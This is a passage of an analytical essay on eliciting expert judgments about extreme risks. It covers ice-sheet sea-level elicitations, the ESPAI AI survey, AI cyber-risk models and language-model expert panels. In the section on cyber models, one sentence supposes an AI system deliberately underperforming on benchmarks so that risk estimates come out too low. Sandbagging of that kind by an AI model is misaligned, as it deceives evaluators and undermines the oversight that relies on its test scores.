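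Even this rule adds probability to the tail. Suppose the answers run from 0 to 900 mm and the extended range ends at 990 mm. If an expert's 95th percentile is 100 mm, the rule spreads their last 5% evenly from 100 to 990 mm. The analysis then treats this expert as giving a 2.8% chance to more than 500 mm, which they may have considered impossible. Three percentiles don't show what an expert thinks about the worst 5% of cases, so any rule for filling in that part is the analyst's choice.

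### How far weighting moved the ice-sheet results

The choice between equal and performance weights made a large difference in one ice-sheet exercise and a modest one in another. These results treat the processes and ice sheets as independent:

| Exercise | Weights | Mean (mm) | Median (mm) | 95th percentile (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, +3 °C by 2100 | Equal | 615 | 581 | 1,120 |
| | Performance | 335 | 307 | 719 |
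| 2018, +5 °C by 2100 | Equal | 623 | 461 | 1,728 |
| | Performance | 589 | 483 | 1,484 |

In the pilot, performance weighting reduced the mean by 46% and the 95th percentile by 36%. In 2018, according to Kurowicka and colleagues, it reduced the mean by 5% and the 95th percentile by 14%, and slightly raised the median. (The 2018 figures leave out the ice sheets' baseline losses, so they differ from the published totals.)

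One reason for the difference is that two experts held all the weight in the pilot, while eight shared it in 2018. Luck may also have helped, because more than half of the 2018 weight went to two glaciologists who disagreed with each other. One expected an average contribution of 789 mm and the other 431 mm, so their views partly cancelled out and the weighted mean was 589 mm. If slightly different test questions had favoured one of them, weighting could have moved the result much further. The small change in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that weights make little difference in general.

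Someone who doesn't trust performance weights should still combine the experts' distributions before taking a best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared predictions with the true answers to test questions in 49 studies. With every expert weighted equally, the average of the experts' medians missed by about 29% more than the median of the linear pool, which is the average of their distributions. These two estimates can differ a lot when the distributions are lopsided. For two log-normal distributions with medians of 1 and 9 and the same relative spread, the average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pool is 3.

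### How ESPAI turns partial answers into a date

ESPAI's best-known result, a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, also comes from a linear pool. Each respondent gave only three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points to get a smooth curve covering every year, then took the mean of all the curves at each year.

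A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey found that some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would be reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of not reaching it in that time from one in ten to one in 5,000. The fitting procedure gives an error of ten percentage points the same weight wherever it occurs, so it tends to match two points closely and fit one near the end poorly.

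Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The 2013 ice-sheet result was far more sensitive to the choice of curves, but it depended on three curves instead of thousands, and its headline figure was a 95th percentile.

Taking the mean of people's dates, rather than of their probabilities, would give absurd results. Among respondents who said when there would be a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that errors in expert point forecasts seem to have very fat tails, and uses simulations to show that averages of such data may never stabilize.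 Collecting more answers may therefore not make the mean more reliable, because one new answer can outweigh all the others.

The geometric mean of odds fails because, in nearly every year, some respondents' curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they alone would determine the result. An analyst can cap the extreme answers first, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean in which every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%.

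He settled on the median, which gives the same answer whether one takes it over probabilities or over dates. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, which ask about nearly the same event but had produced very different forecasts. His calculations gave these dates:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
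| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey's own paper gives 2116 for occupations, not 2110.) The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from merging the questions, since the mean and the median give similar 50% dates when each question is analysed separately. Using the median changes the ends of the forecast more. The mean is above the median in the early years, when most people give a very low probability and a few give a high one, and below it in later years, when most people are nearly certain and a few are not. Using the median removes the influence of both minorities, so the combined forecast looks more confident.

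Someone preparing for AI that arrives early would lose important information by relying on a single combined estimate. The median respondent put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it above 60% and another quarter below 1%. Respondents were even more divided about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near zero and another near certainty, with the average between them.

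Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, but very high confidence in showing the middle half of the respondents' curves around the combined one. He is moderately confident about merging the two questions, arguing that people will otherwise quote whichever single number they like. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

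That is a fair reason to publish a combined date, and ESPAI already combines its fixed-probability and fixed-year answers, which gave forecasts for tasks 17 years apart. But 2073 is a compromise between contradictory answers. Readers who see only that date will not learn that asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves the forecast by more than 60 years.

### The median and the mean for extinction

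For the probability of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, ESPAI's respondents gave single percentages, so no curve fitting is involved. The 2023 results still depend heavily on the summary:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
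| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Newspapers usually quote the median of 5%. The mean for the general question about AI advances is 16.2%, about three times as high, because the upper half of respondents gave much higher answers. The lower half answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

The mean can also reveal differences that the median does not. Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5% but lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. That drop is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but one would expect a drop if respondents took the time limit into account.

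Suppose a safeguard would be worth its cost if the risk were 10% but not if it were 5%. A government would reject it based on the median and accept it based on the mean. If the government considers every respondent equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because a decision about a disaster has to take into account a serious chance that the worried minority is right. A coastal planner should use the linear pool for the same reason.

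However, the mean is only as reliable as the high answers that raise it. Some people write 50% to mean that they have no idea. If a tenth of the respondents did so, they would add five points to the mean, and the median might not move at all. Bamber and colleagues could ask a glaciologist to explain an unusually high estimate, and they had that person's test scores. AI Impacts has no such explanations or scores for the researchers whose high answers put its mean at 16% when its median is 5%. I would still treat the mean as the better starting point for a decision, and the gap between the mean and the median as a measure of how much depends on people whose judgment hasn't been tested.

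The linear pool is the safest of these rules for the tail, but the pooled range alone doesn't show whether the experts are unsure or confident and in disagreement. In the sea-level example, one expert is confident of about 40 cm and the other of about 120 cm. The pooled 90% range would be the same, 27 to 133 cm, if both had been unsure and each had given that range. A city might reasonably build the same wall in either case, but if the experts are confident and disagree, someone should find out which of them is wrong before construction starts.

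## Estimating extremes that occur together

Pooling gives a planner a separate range for each process on each ice sheet, such as Greenland's runoff or its discharge. A sea wall has to withstand the sum of them all, which depends on how likely several of them are to be high in the same future. The separate ranges contain no information about that likelihood.

If two safety valves at a chemical plant each fail 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if one failure makes the other 50% likely, perhaps because the same frost jams both valves, both fail 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.5). Engineers who knew each valve's failure rate exactly but wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of both failing by a factor of ten.

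### Why experts do better with the parts

Experts usually find it easier to estimate the parts of a catastrophe than the whole. Murray and colleagues, whose method for modelling AI risk uses the IDEA protocol, point out that estimating a single broad probability requires an expert to weigh many factors at once. Answers to narrower questions are easier to compare with data, and together they show which step contributes most to the risk and where a defence would help.

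They also describe the drawbacks of splitting a question into narrower ones. An expert estimating how likely a state's hackers are to get into a network can draw on the general record of break-ins. Splitting the question into particular routes leaves out any route that nobody thought of. Two experts may also picture different attacks when they answer a narrow question, so their combined answers may not describe any possible attack.

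Even when the estimate for each part is right, an analyst can combine them incorrectly. For 2300, under the hotter of the two scenarios in the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, the pooled 95th percentiles were 332 cm for Greenland, 378 cm for West Antarctica and 498 cm for East Antarctica, excluding baseline losses. Their sum, 1,208 cm, is the 95th percentile of the total only if the three ice sheets always reach their extremes together. Bamber and colleagues calculated a 95th percentile for the total of 823 cm if the ice sheets are independent and 966 cm with the links their experts described. The chance that all three exceed their 95th percentiles at once is 5% if they are perfectly linked and 0.0125% if they are independent.

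Weak correlations matter more as more uncertain quantities are added together. The briefing note for the glaciologists gives the example of adding up 500 such quantities, such as the losses from 500 glaciers, with a correlation of only 0.2 between any two. An analyst who ignores that correlation gets a range for the total that is ten times too narrow.

### Asking glaciologists about two extremes at once

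Three processes on three ice sheets give nine quantities and 36 possible pairs. The organisers cut these to ten pairs that seemed large and relevant, plus three links between ice sheets. These links covered only discharge, which the group considered the most important process for sea level.

For each pair, the experts answered two questions. If X exceeds its median, how likely is Y to exceed its own median? And if X exceeds its 95th percentile, how likely is Y to exceed its own 95th percentile? The second question measures tail dependence, the tendency of one quantity to be extreme when another is extreme. Many scientists are unfamiliar with the idea, so the organisers explained it in a presentation first. Experts could answer in numbers or in words, and Kurowicka and colleagues give the scale that the analysts used to translate between them:

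| Answer | Chance that Y exceeds its median, if X does | Chance that Y exceeds its 95th percentile, if X does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% |
| Positive | 70% | 50% |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% |
| Independent | 50% | 5% |
| Weak negative | 40% | 3% |
| Negative | 30% | 2% |
| Strong negative | 20% | 1% |

An expert could choose different rows for the two questions, sometimes with good reason. The briefing note compares two Greenland glaciers, Jakobshavn in the west and Petermann, 1,274 km to the north. In ordinary years each responds to its own local weather, so an expert can infer little about one from a higher-than-usual ice loss at the other. But a huge loss at Jakobshavn would suggest large-scale warming, which would probably affect Petermann too. To answer the tail question, an expert has to consider whether the causes that could push one quantity to its extreme would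 also push the other.

Some links between processes reduce the total sea level rise. Snowfall lowers sea level, so if warming brings heavy snow and heavy melting together, their effects partly cancel out.

### Why a Gaussian model misses joint extremes

Analysts use a mathematical function called a copula to describe how quantities move together without changing each quantity's own distribution. The most common is the Gaussian copula, which links quantities the way correlated bell curves are linked. Some popular spreadsheet add-ons for risk analysis offer only this one.

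The trouble is that the link in a Gaussian copula fades towards the extremes. Take a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.6 and a Gumbel copula, a type with a stronger upper tail, chosen so that both give Y a 70% chance of exceeding its median when X does:

| If X exceeds its | Gaussian: chance that Y exceeds its own | Gumbel: chance that Y exceeds its own |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 70% |
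| 95th percentile | 31% | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 19% | 48% |

Further into the tail, the Gumbel figure stays near 48%, while the Gaussian figure falls towards zero, as it does for any correlation short of a perfect one. An analyst who measured the link between two glaciers in ordinary years and put it into a Gaussian copula would therefore be assuming that the link nearly disappears in a disaster.

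Bamber and colleagues instead built a separate joint distribution for each of the eight experts who had weight in the final result:

1. Take the expert's own range for each of the nine quantities.
2. For each pair, choose the copula that comes closest to the expert's two answers. Kurowicka and colleagues' later version chooses among five families, including one for experts who see no link in ordinary conditions but a link in the extremes.
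3. Connect the pairs in a network. Where the organisers asked about no direct link, assume that two quantities are related only through the others.
4. Draw thousands of random futures from the network. In each one, work out the total for the three ice sheets.
5. Average the eight experts' distributions for the total, using their performance weights.

Because the averaging comes last, each expert's views on dependence stay attached to that expert's own ranges.

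Kurowicka and colleagues could not always match an expert's answers. One expert saw a strong link between Greenland's runoff and discharge, with a target of 70% for the tail question. This was hard to reconcile with the same expert's answers about snowfall, and the closest fit was 47%. With nine quantities, people can easily give answers that no available copula can satisfy, and they have no simple way to notice.

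### What dependence did to the sea-level estimate

Kurowicka and colleagues published their reanalysis in 2024. It covers the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, leaving out baseline losses:

| | Processes independent | With the experts' dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 589 mm | 587 mm |
| 5th percentile | 15 mm | 0 mm |
| Median | 483 mm | 436 mm |
| 95th percentile | 1,484 mm | 1,654 mm |
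| Level with a 1% chance of being exceeded | about 2,000 mm | about 2,600 mm |
| Chance of more than 2 m | 1% | 4.8% |

Dependence between the parts widens the spread of the total but hardly changes its mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means however the parts are linked. The effect grows towards the extreme, with the 95th percentile rising by 11% and the 1% level by about 30%. Someone who looked only at the mean or the median would conclude that dependence made no difference or even made the future slightly safer.

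The 4.8% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If 5% of the probability lies above 1,654 mm and 4.8% lies above 2,000 mm, only 0.2% lies between those values, yet 3.8% would have to lie between 2,000 and 2,600 mm. A smooth tail through the other two points would give about a 3% chance of more than 2 m. That is still three times the figure for independent processes, and a planner could reasonably use it as the more cautious estimate of the effect of dependence.

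The comparison is also between including all dependence and including none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tail dependence. The organisers' pilot with 3 °C of warming does isolate it. With performance weights, the pilot's 95th percentile was 719 mm if the processes were independent, 749 mm if they were linked only at the median, and 785 mm once the tail answers were included. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from the question about extremes. Both steps were small compared with the 401 mm reduction from weighting. In the 2018 elicitation, weighting subtracted 244 mm and dependence added back 170 mm.

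Dependence and the long tails of the separate ranges also change each ice sheet's share of the total in the worst cases. In Bamber and colleagues' results for the same scenario, East Antarctica contributes 6 cm of the 67 cm mean, or 9%. In the worst tenth of futures, it contributes an average of 39 cm out of 194 cm, or 20%, while Greenland's share falls from about half to less than a third. A research agency that divided its money according to shares of the mean would give East Antarctica too little for its importance in the worst futures.

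Nobody has tested how good the glaciologists are at judging dependence, since their test questions covered only single quantities. The organisers also asked about dependence at only one date and temperature, then applied the answers to all the others. The ice sheets seem unlikely to be linked in the same way at 2 °C in 2050 as at 5 °C in 2300. But leaving dependence out would have meant assuming that the ice sheets are independent, which hardly any of the eight experts believed.

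### AI risk models built from steps

Surveys such as ESPAI ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe as a whole, so each respondent has to combine the parts mentally. Some researchers have started to model the parts explicitly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four factors:

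annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident records and case studies, then asked how the factors would change as AI improves. An expert might see a hacking task from a benchmark and estimate the chance that criminals could get into a company's network if they had an AI system that could solve this task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark score to risk. When a new AI system appears, an analyst can use its score to read the risk off the curve without calling the experts back.

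This takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, but the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

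The models do account for one kind of dependence. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the experts estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had worked. For the chemical plant, this means asking how likely the second valve is to fail once the first has failed, which gives the correct 2.5%. Mentioning only the previous step is enough if an attacker can't reach that step without completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise the experts would need to know about the earlier steps too.

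For each simulated future, the team also drew all the factors from the same expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high number of attackers is paired with that pessimist's high damage. The ice-sheet analysts similarly kept each glaciologist's answers together.

But the experts did not say how the factors in their own estimates are correlated. In the paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that they don't measure this link. They mention copulas as a way to represent links whose causes are unclear, but decided against them for simplicity. They say their method probably underestimates the total where damage has a very long tail, and recommend modelling such risks separately.

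Leaving out these links may matter more here than it did for the ice sheets, because the factors are multiplied. This kind of dependence makes extreme totals more likely in a sum without changing the average, but in a product it also raises the average. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the number of attacks will be ten times its usual level, and a 5% chance that the damage per attack will be ten times its usual level. If the two are independent, the average annual damage is 2.1 times the usual level. If either increase makes the other 50% likely, the average is 3.9 times the usual level.

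A shared cause can also affect many models at once. All nine cyber models depend on benchmark scores, and a score may understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Every estimate would then be too low, and adding more attack scenarios would not correct the error.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence, and they recommend copulas among other tools. They cite a 2025 proposal by Elija Perrier, one of their co-authors, to combine copulas with Markov chains, which describe processes where each stage depends on the one before. Jackson and colleagues write that networks of linked probabilities are hard to fill in because experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers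 for them.

### Language models as the experts

Nine models with dozens of estimates each were too much work for a small group of busy specialists, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate the experts for the rest. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from Claude's.

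Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose running a whole Delphi study this way, with five simulated experts and another instance of the language model to summarise their answers between rounds. Nobody can check the quantities that matter most, so they tested the panels on a related task with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the estimates had relied on information the language models already had about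 those systems.

The panels were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their ranges from the lowest to the highest plausible value contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals. This is a serious weakness for estimating the tail, because a question about exceeding the 95th percentile makes little sense if the stated percentile is far too low.

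Five simulated experts are also far from independent of one another. In the ransomware study, changing the persona moved first-round estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the underlying language model moved them by 4.8. After the panels received the summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models was still 4.4.

For one question, the worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts estimated the ransom among victims who pay, as intended. In each panel, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The one Claude persona that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Several glaciologists had also misread their questionnaire, but in this case Lorenz and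 Fritz could read the reasoning, reword the question and run it again. All the personas then started close to $550,000.

The panels disagreed most about open-ended quantities. One question started from a baseline of ten ransomware groups. For the most capable AI system, the human median was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of victims, so their written reasons do not explain the gap.

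Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation. The GPT-5.1 panel cost $17 and took 24 minutes. With strong warming, both panels' medians for 2050 were about 65 mm, roughly half the glaciologists' 120 mm under equal weighting. For 2300, the two panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Giving the GPT-5.1 panel observations from after 2018 lowered its medians by 11 to 28%. The low cost makes it practical to update an estimate whenever new data arrive, but agreement with the glaciologists is weak evidence of skill, because the language models' training data may have included the 2018 results.

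Neither the cyber models nor these panels elicited tail dependence. The cyber experts judged whether one step would succeed after another, which links yes-or-no events, and the ice-sheet replication covered the glaciologists' ranges but not their questions about joint extremes. An organiser could easily ask, "If the number of AI-assisted attacks exceeds your 95th percentile next year, how likely is the damage per attack to exceed your 95th percentile for damage?" Human experts might manage a dozen such pairs and a language model could answer hundreds in an afternoon, but someone would first have to show that the model's answers about pairs are more trustworthy than its ranges.

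### Catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress

LEAP has come closer to this kind of question with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. In its June 2026 forecasts, the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts resemble the glaciologists' tail question because they connect two extremes, the pace of progress and the amount of harm, but they don't connect two kinds of harm.

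The fivefold gap between the forecasts for rapid and slow progress is almost as wide as the one between the XPT's superforecasters and AI specialists on a catastrophe of the same size. A single overall figure would hide it. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, ignoring anything in between, the overall risk would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. That figure would be wrong by a factor of two or more in either case. By 2030 people should have a fair idea of which case they are in and can then use the matching forecast.

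The forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways. Governments may have regulated less, companies may have competed harder, and the technology may have been easier to build and misuse.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a careless world has an 11% risk of catastrophe and a careful world has 1%, whatever the speed of progress. If 90% of rapid worlds and 10% of slow worlds are careless, then

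risk if rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

risk if slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

This example uses LEAP's figures, but it assumes that the speed of progress has no effect on the risk, so a law that slowed progress without making anyone more careful would not save any lives.

The speed of AI progress may well affect the risk, because rapid progress leaves less time to find safeguards and more years before 2100 in which powerful systems could do harm. To separate this effect from everything else that comes with rapid progress, a survey organiser would have to ask forecasters about an intervention. Forecasters could estimate the risk if an international agreement held AI at its current level until 2030, and the risk if the same governments tried to reach that agreement and narrowly failed. The two scenarios would be alike in most other respects, so a difference between the estimates would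 be much closer to the effect that forecasters expect from slowing down.

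## Reporting an elicited tail and deciding how far to rely on it

The modelling of joint extremes took a lot of work, but most people who use the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation see only a few percentiles. Bamber and colleagues published these results for 2100, in centimetres of sea-level rise since 2000:

| | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2 °C of warming | 26 | 12–53 | 81 |
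| Ice sheets, 5 °C of warming | 51 | 22–112 | 178 |
| All sources, 2 °C of warming | 69 | 49–98 | 126 |
| All sources, 5 °C of warming | 111 | 79–174 | 238 |

To estimate total sea-level rise, they added existing projections for warming seawater, mountain glaciers and water stored on land. This gave a 5% chance of more than 2.38 m with 5 °C of warming, and they concluded that coastal planners should use scenarios above 2 m.

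The reported 99th percentile of 3.29 m deserves much less trust than the median because the experts gave no estimates above the 95th percentile.

The 2018 panel was less certain than the one Bamber and Aspinall questioned in 2012. The earlier panel's 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 74 cm wide, for warming of about 3.5 °C. The 2018 panel's range was 78 cm wide at only 2 °C, and 171 cm wide at 5 °C. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning". Between the two panels, modellers had begun to include new feedbacks, such as collapsing ice cliffs and impurities that darken Greenland's surface, and satellites had recorded growing ice losses. A specialist who learns of a new way that ice could be lost should widen their range until someone works out how large the effect is. That explanation is plausible, but the panels also had different members, questions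 and weights, so it's hard to say how much of the widening came from learning.

Greenland's range, the narrowest of the three ice sheets in 2012, also grew. In 2018 its 95th percentile at 5 °C of warming was 99 cm, slightly above West Antarctica's 93 cm, so the experts' tail doesn't come from Antarctic ice cliffs alone.

### What the IPCC did with the elicitation

The IPCC describes uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Confidence reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In the sea-level chapter of its 2021 report, the IPCC had four ways to project the ice sheets' contribution. Two were comparisons of many ice-sheet models, and the others were the single model with ice-cliff collapse and the 2018 elicitation.

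*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the chapter combined estimates from different methods using probability boxes, or p-boxes. Suppose one method puts the 17th and 83rd percentiles at 0.5 and 0.9 m, and another puts them at 0.6 and 1.6 m. The box runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd, which is 0.5 to 1.6 m. Both methods then give at least a 66% chance that the true value lies inside.

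Unlike a linear pool, a p-box doesn't require a weight for each method, so it suits authors who can't agree on the weights. But adding another method can only widen the box or leave it unchanged. The box's upper edge always comes from the most extreme method, however little anyone trusts that method.

The IPCC chapter used two boxes. The first included only the two model comparisons, which were rated medium confidence, and it supplied the report's main "likely" range of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions. The second added the elicitation and the ice-cliff model, and was rated low confidence. Its 83rd percentile, which *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives as 1.61 m, became a dashed curve in the summary for policymakers. The chapter's own figure shows the second box as lightly shaded ranges beside the main projections.

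The IPCC attached no likelihood to this second range, so readers of its summary learn that a very high rise is possible but not how probable it is. Bamber and colleagues had set out to provide that probability, and their study gives a 5% chance of a rise of more than 2.38 m at 5 °C.

The summary labels the curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which makes this harder to follow. The IPCC's definition of that phrase covers outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues say that "not well known" is the part that matters here. Someone who reads only the label will reasonably conclude that the IPCC thinks the outcome is improbable.

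For 2300, the methods differ so much that a single range would mislead. Under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives 9.5 to 16.2 m, and all the other methods together give 1.7 to 6.3 m. A p-box covering both would run from 1.7 to 16.2 m, and its middle would fall outside both ranges.

### How the chapter's authors reached agreement

The making of the dashed curve is unusually well documented. O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2024) studied the chapter's authors while they worked, the first time the IPCC had let researchers observe its process. According to Clase, in *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level*, the project included 71 interviews with the chapter's 18 authors and access to all four of their main meetings. Oppenheimer had also co-written the 2018 elicitation, so he was not a neutral observer.

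The authors disagreed strongly about the new Antarctic research, and outside reviewers added their own demands. Anthropology News describes an earlier argument among specialists about whether the ice-cliff projections were alarmist or simply alarming. Jessica O'Reilly, who led the study, told Clase that scientists would normally wait for such debates to settle, but the IPCC had deadlines. A separate curve probably helped, because authors who doubted the ice-cliff model could publish its results without endorsing them.

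Robert Kopp, one of the chapter's authors, had co-written the elicitation study, and another, Sophie Nowicki, was one of the 22 glaciologists who took part. So the low rating can't be explained simply by outsiders misunderstanding the method.

The reason for the low rating was more specific than the IPCC's objections in 2013. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) explain in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* that nobody knew how many of the experts had included poorly understood processes, such as cliff collapse, in their ranges. The complaint is fair, because although the glaciologists had ranked the processes they thought most important, a ranking doesn't show how many centimetres of a 95th-percentile estimate come from cliff collapse.

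### From a published tail to a sea wall

The IPCC had good reason to worry about how people would read its figures. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on numbers from the 2013 report and had no IPCC author on the team. The IPCC meant its likely range to have about a two-in-three chance of containing the actual rise, but four of the five teams treated it as a 90% range, and none read it as intended. That mistake cancels the allowance the IPCC had made for faults that its models might share.

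Written warnings were little more effective. The 2013 report's caution about an Antarctic collapse was right beside its table. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for such a collapse, but only one cited the caution as its reason. Because of this experience, the 2021 report includes the low-confidence range in its main figures and tables.

An elicited tail can also be far from anything the experts said. In 2014 Kopp and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the IPCC's results and to the Antarctic figures from Bamber and Aspinall's first elicitation. The curve gave a 0.1% chance of more than 2.45 m of sea-level rise by 2100. Lipscomb and colleagues trace the 2.5 m "Extreme" scenario in a 2017 US government report to this number. The experts had given no percentile above the 95th, so the 2.45 m figure came almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

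California then based its 2018 guidance on the 2.5 m scenario and added regional effects. For San Francisco the high-end figure was 3.1 m, which planners were to use for anything whose failure would seriously endanger the public. The state's high-end figure had been 1.4 m in 2013 and fell to 2.0 m in 2024. Lipscomb and colleagues call this "whiplash" and blame the decision to adopt low-confidence projections. A county that had bought land or designed a levee for 3.1 m would have spent money to meet a figure that the state withdrew six years later.

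One proposal is that planners base near-term spending only on claims that several independent lines of good evidence support with at least medium confidence. Its example is a levee meant to last 75 years. If the likely upper bound for sea-level rise is 1.0 m, with a small chance of 1.5 m, engineers might build for 1.0 m and leave room to reinforce the levee later. If a new, low-confidence paper then projects 3 m, they should allow for that too if doing so costs about the same, but they shouldn't buy a much wider strip of land for it.

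That advice works better for a levee, which engineers can raise later, than for a power station or a hospital, which are hard to move. Low confidence also isn't the same as low probability, so a planner who acts only on well-supported claims will tend to leave out the tail when the science is immature. A 2019 IPCC special report took a different approach to such cases. According to Kopp and colleagues, it said that people deciding on critical infrastructure also consider values above the likely range, including those from expert elicitation.

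Other researchers have tried to give planners a high-end figure without an elicited probability. A 2022 study led by Roderik van de Wal, the critic of the first ice-sheet elicitation, asked how much each source could plausibly add by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. Lipscomb and colleagues list its answers:

| Source | High-end contribution by 2100 (m) |
|---|---|
| Antarctica | 0.59 |
| Warming seawater | 0.36 |
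| Greenland | 0.29 |
| Mountain glaciers | 0.27 |
| Water stored on land | 0.04 |
| Total if all reach their high end together | 1.55 |
| Total if they are independent | 1.27 |

Lipscomb and colleagues see an emerging consensus that scientists can rule out a sea-level rise above 1.5 m by 2100 with at least medium confidence. This conflicts sharply with the 2018 elicitation, whose published percentiles suggest about a one-in-four chance of such a rise at 5 °C of warming. Greenland accounts for much of the difference. In van de Wal's study, Greenland's high-end contribution is 29 cm, less than a third of the glaciologists' 95th percentile of 99 cm.

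### Ice-cliff research since 2024

Newer work on ice cliffs mostly favours the lower figures. Morlighem and colleagues removed the floating ice from Thwaites Glacier in three models and found no runaway retreat from its present position. As a harder test, they then forced the grounding line inland by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a much deeper basin, and removed the floating ice again. This left cliffs above their failure threshold of 135 m over large areas. In all three models, the glacier retreated a little in the first couple of years, then stopped retreating because it had sped up and thinned.

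The result could have depended on their rule for cliff failure, which differs from the one in the 2016 projections. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, tested the original rule in a high-resolution model. Tall cliffs on fast-flowing glaciers retreated at first, but the ice soon deformed, which lowered the cliffs and reversed the retreat. On slow-flowing ice with cliffs above 80 m, the rule produced a steady retreat that nobody observes there today. Even the original rule is therefore unlikely to cause a sustained retreat of the fast glaciers under current conditions, though a much warmer climate might be different.

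Hilmar Gudmundsson, who co-authored both studies, and Hélène Seroussi, who co-authored the first, sat on the 2018 panel. Repeating the elicitation could show how much work like theirs has changed the panel's views.

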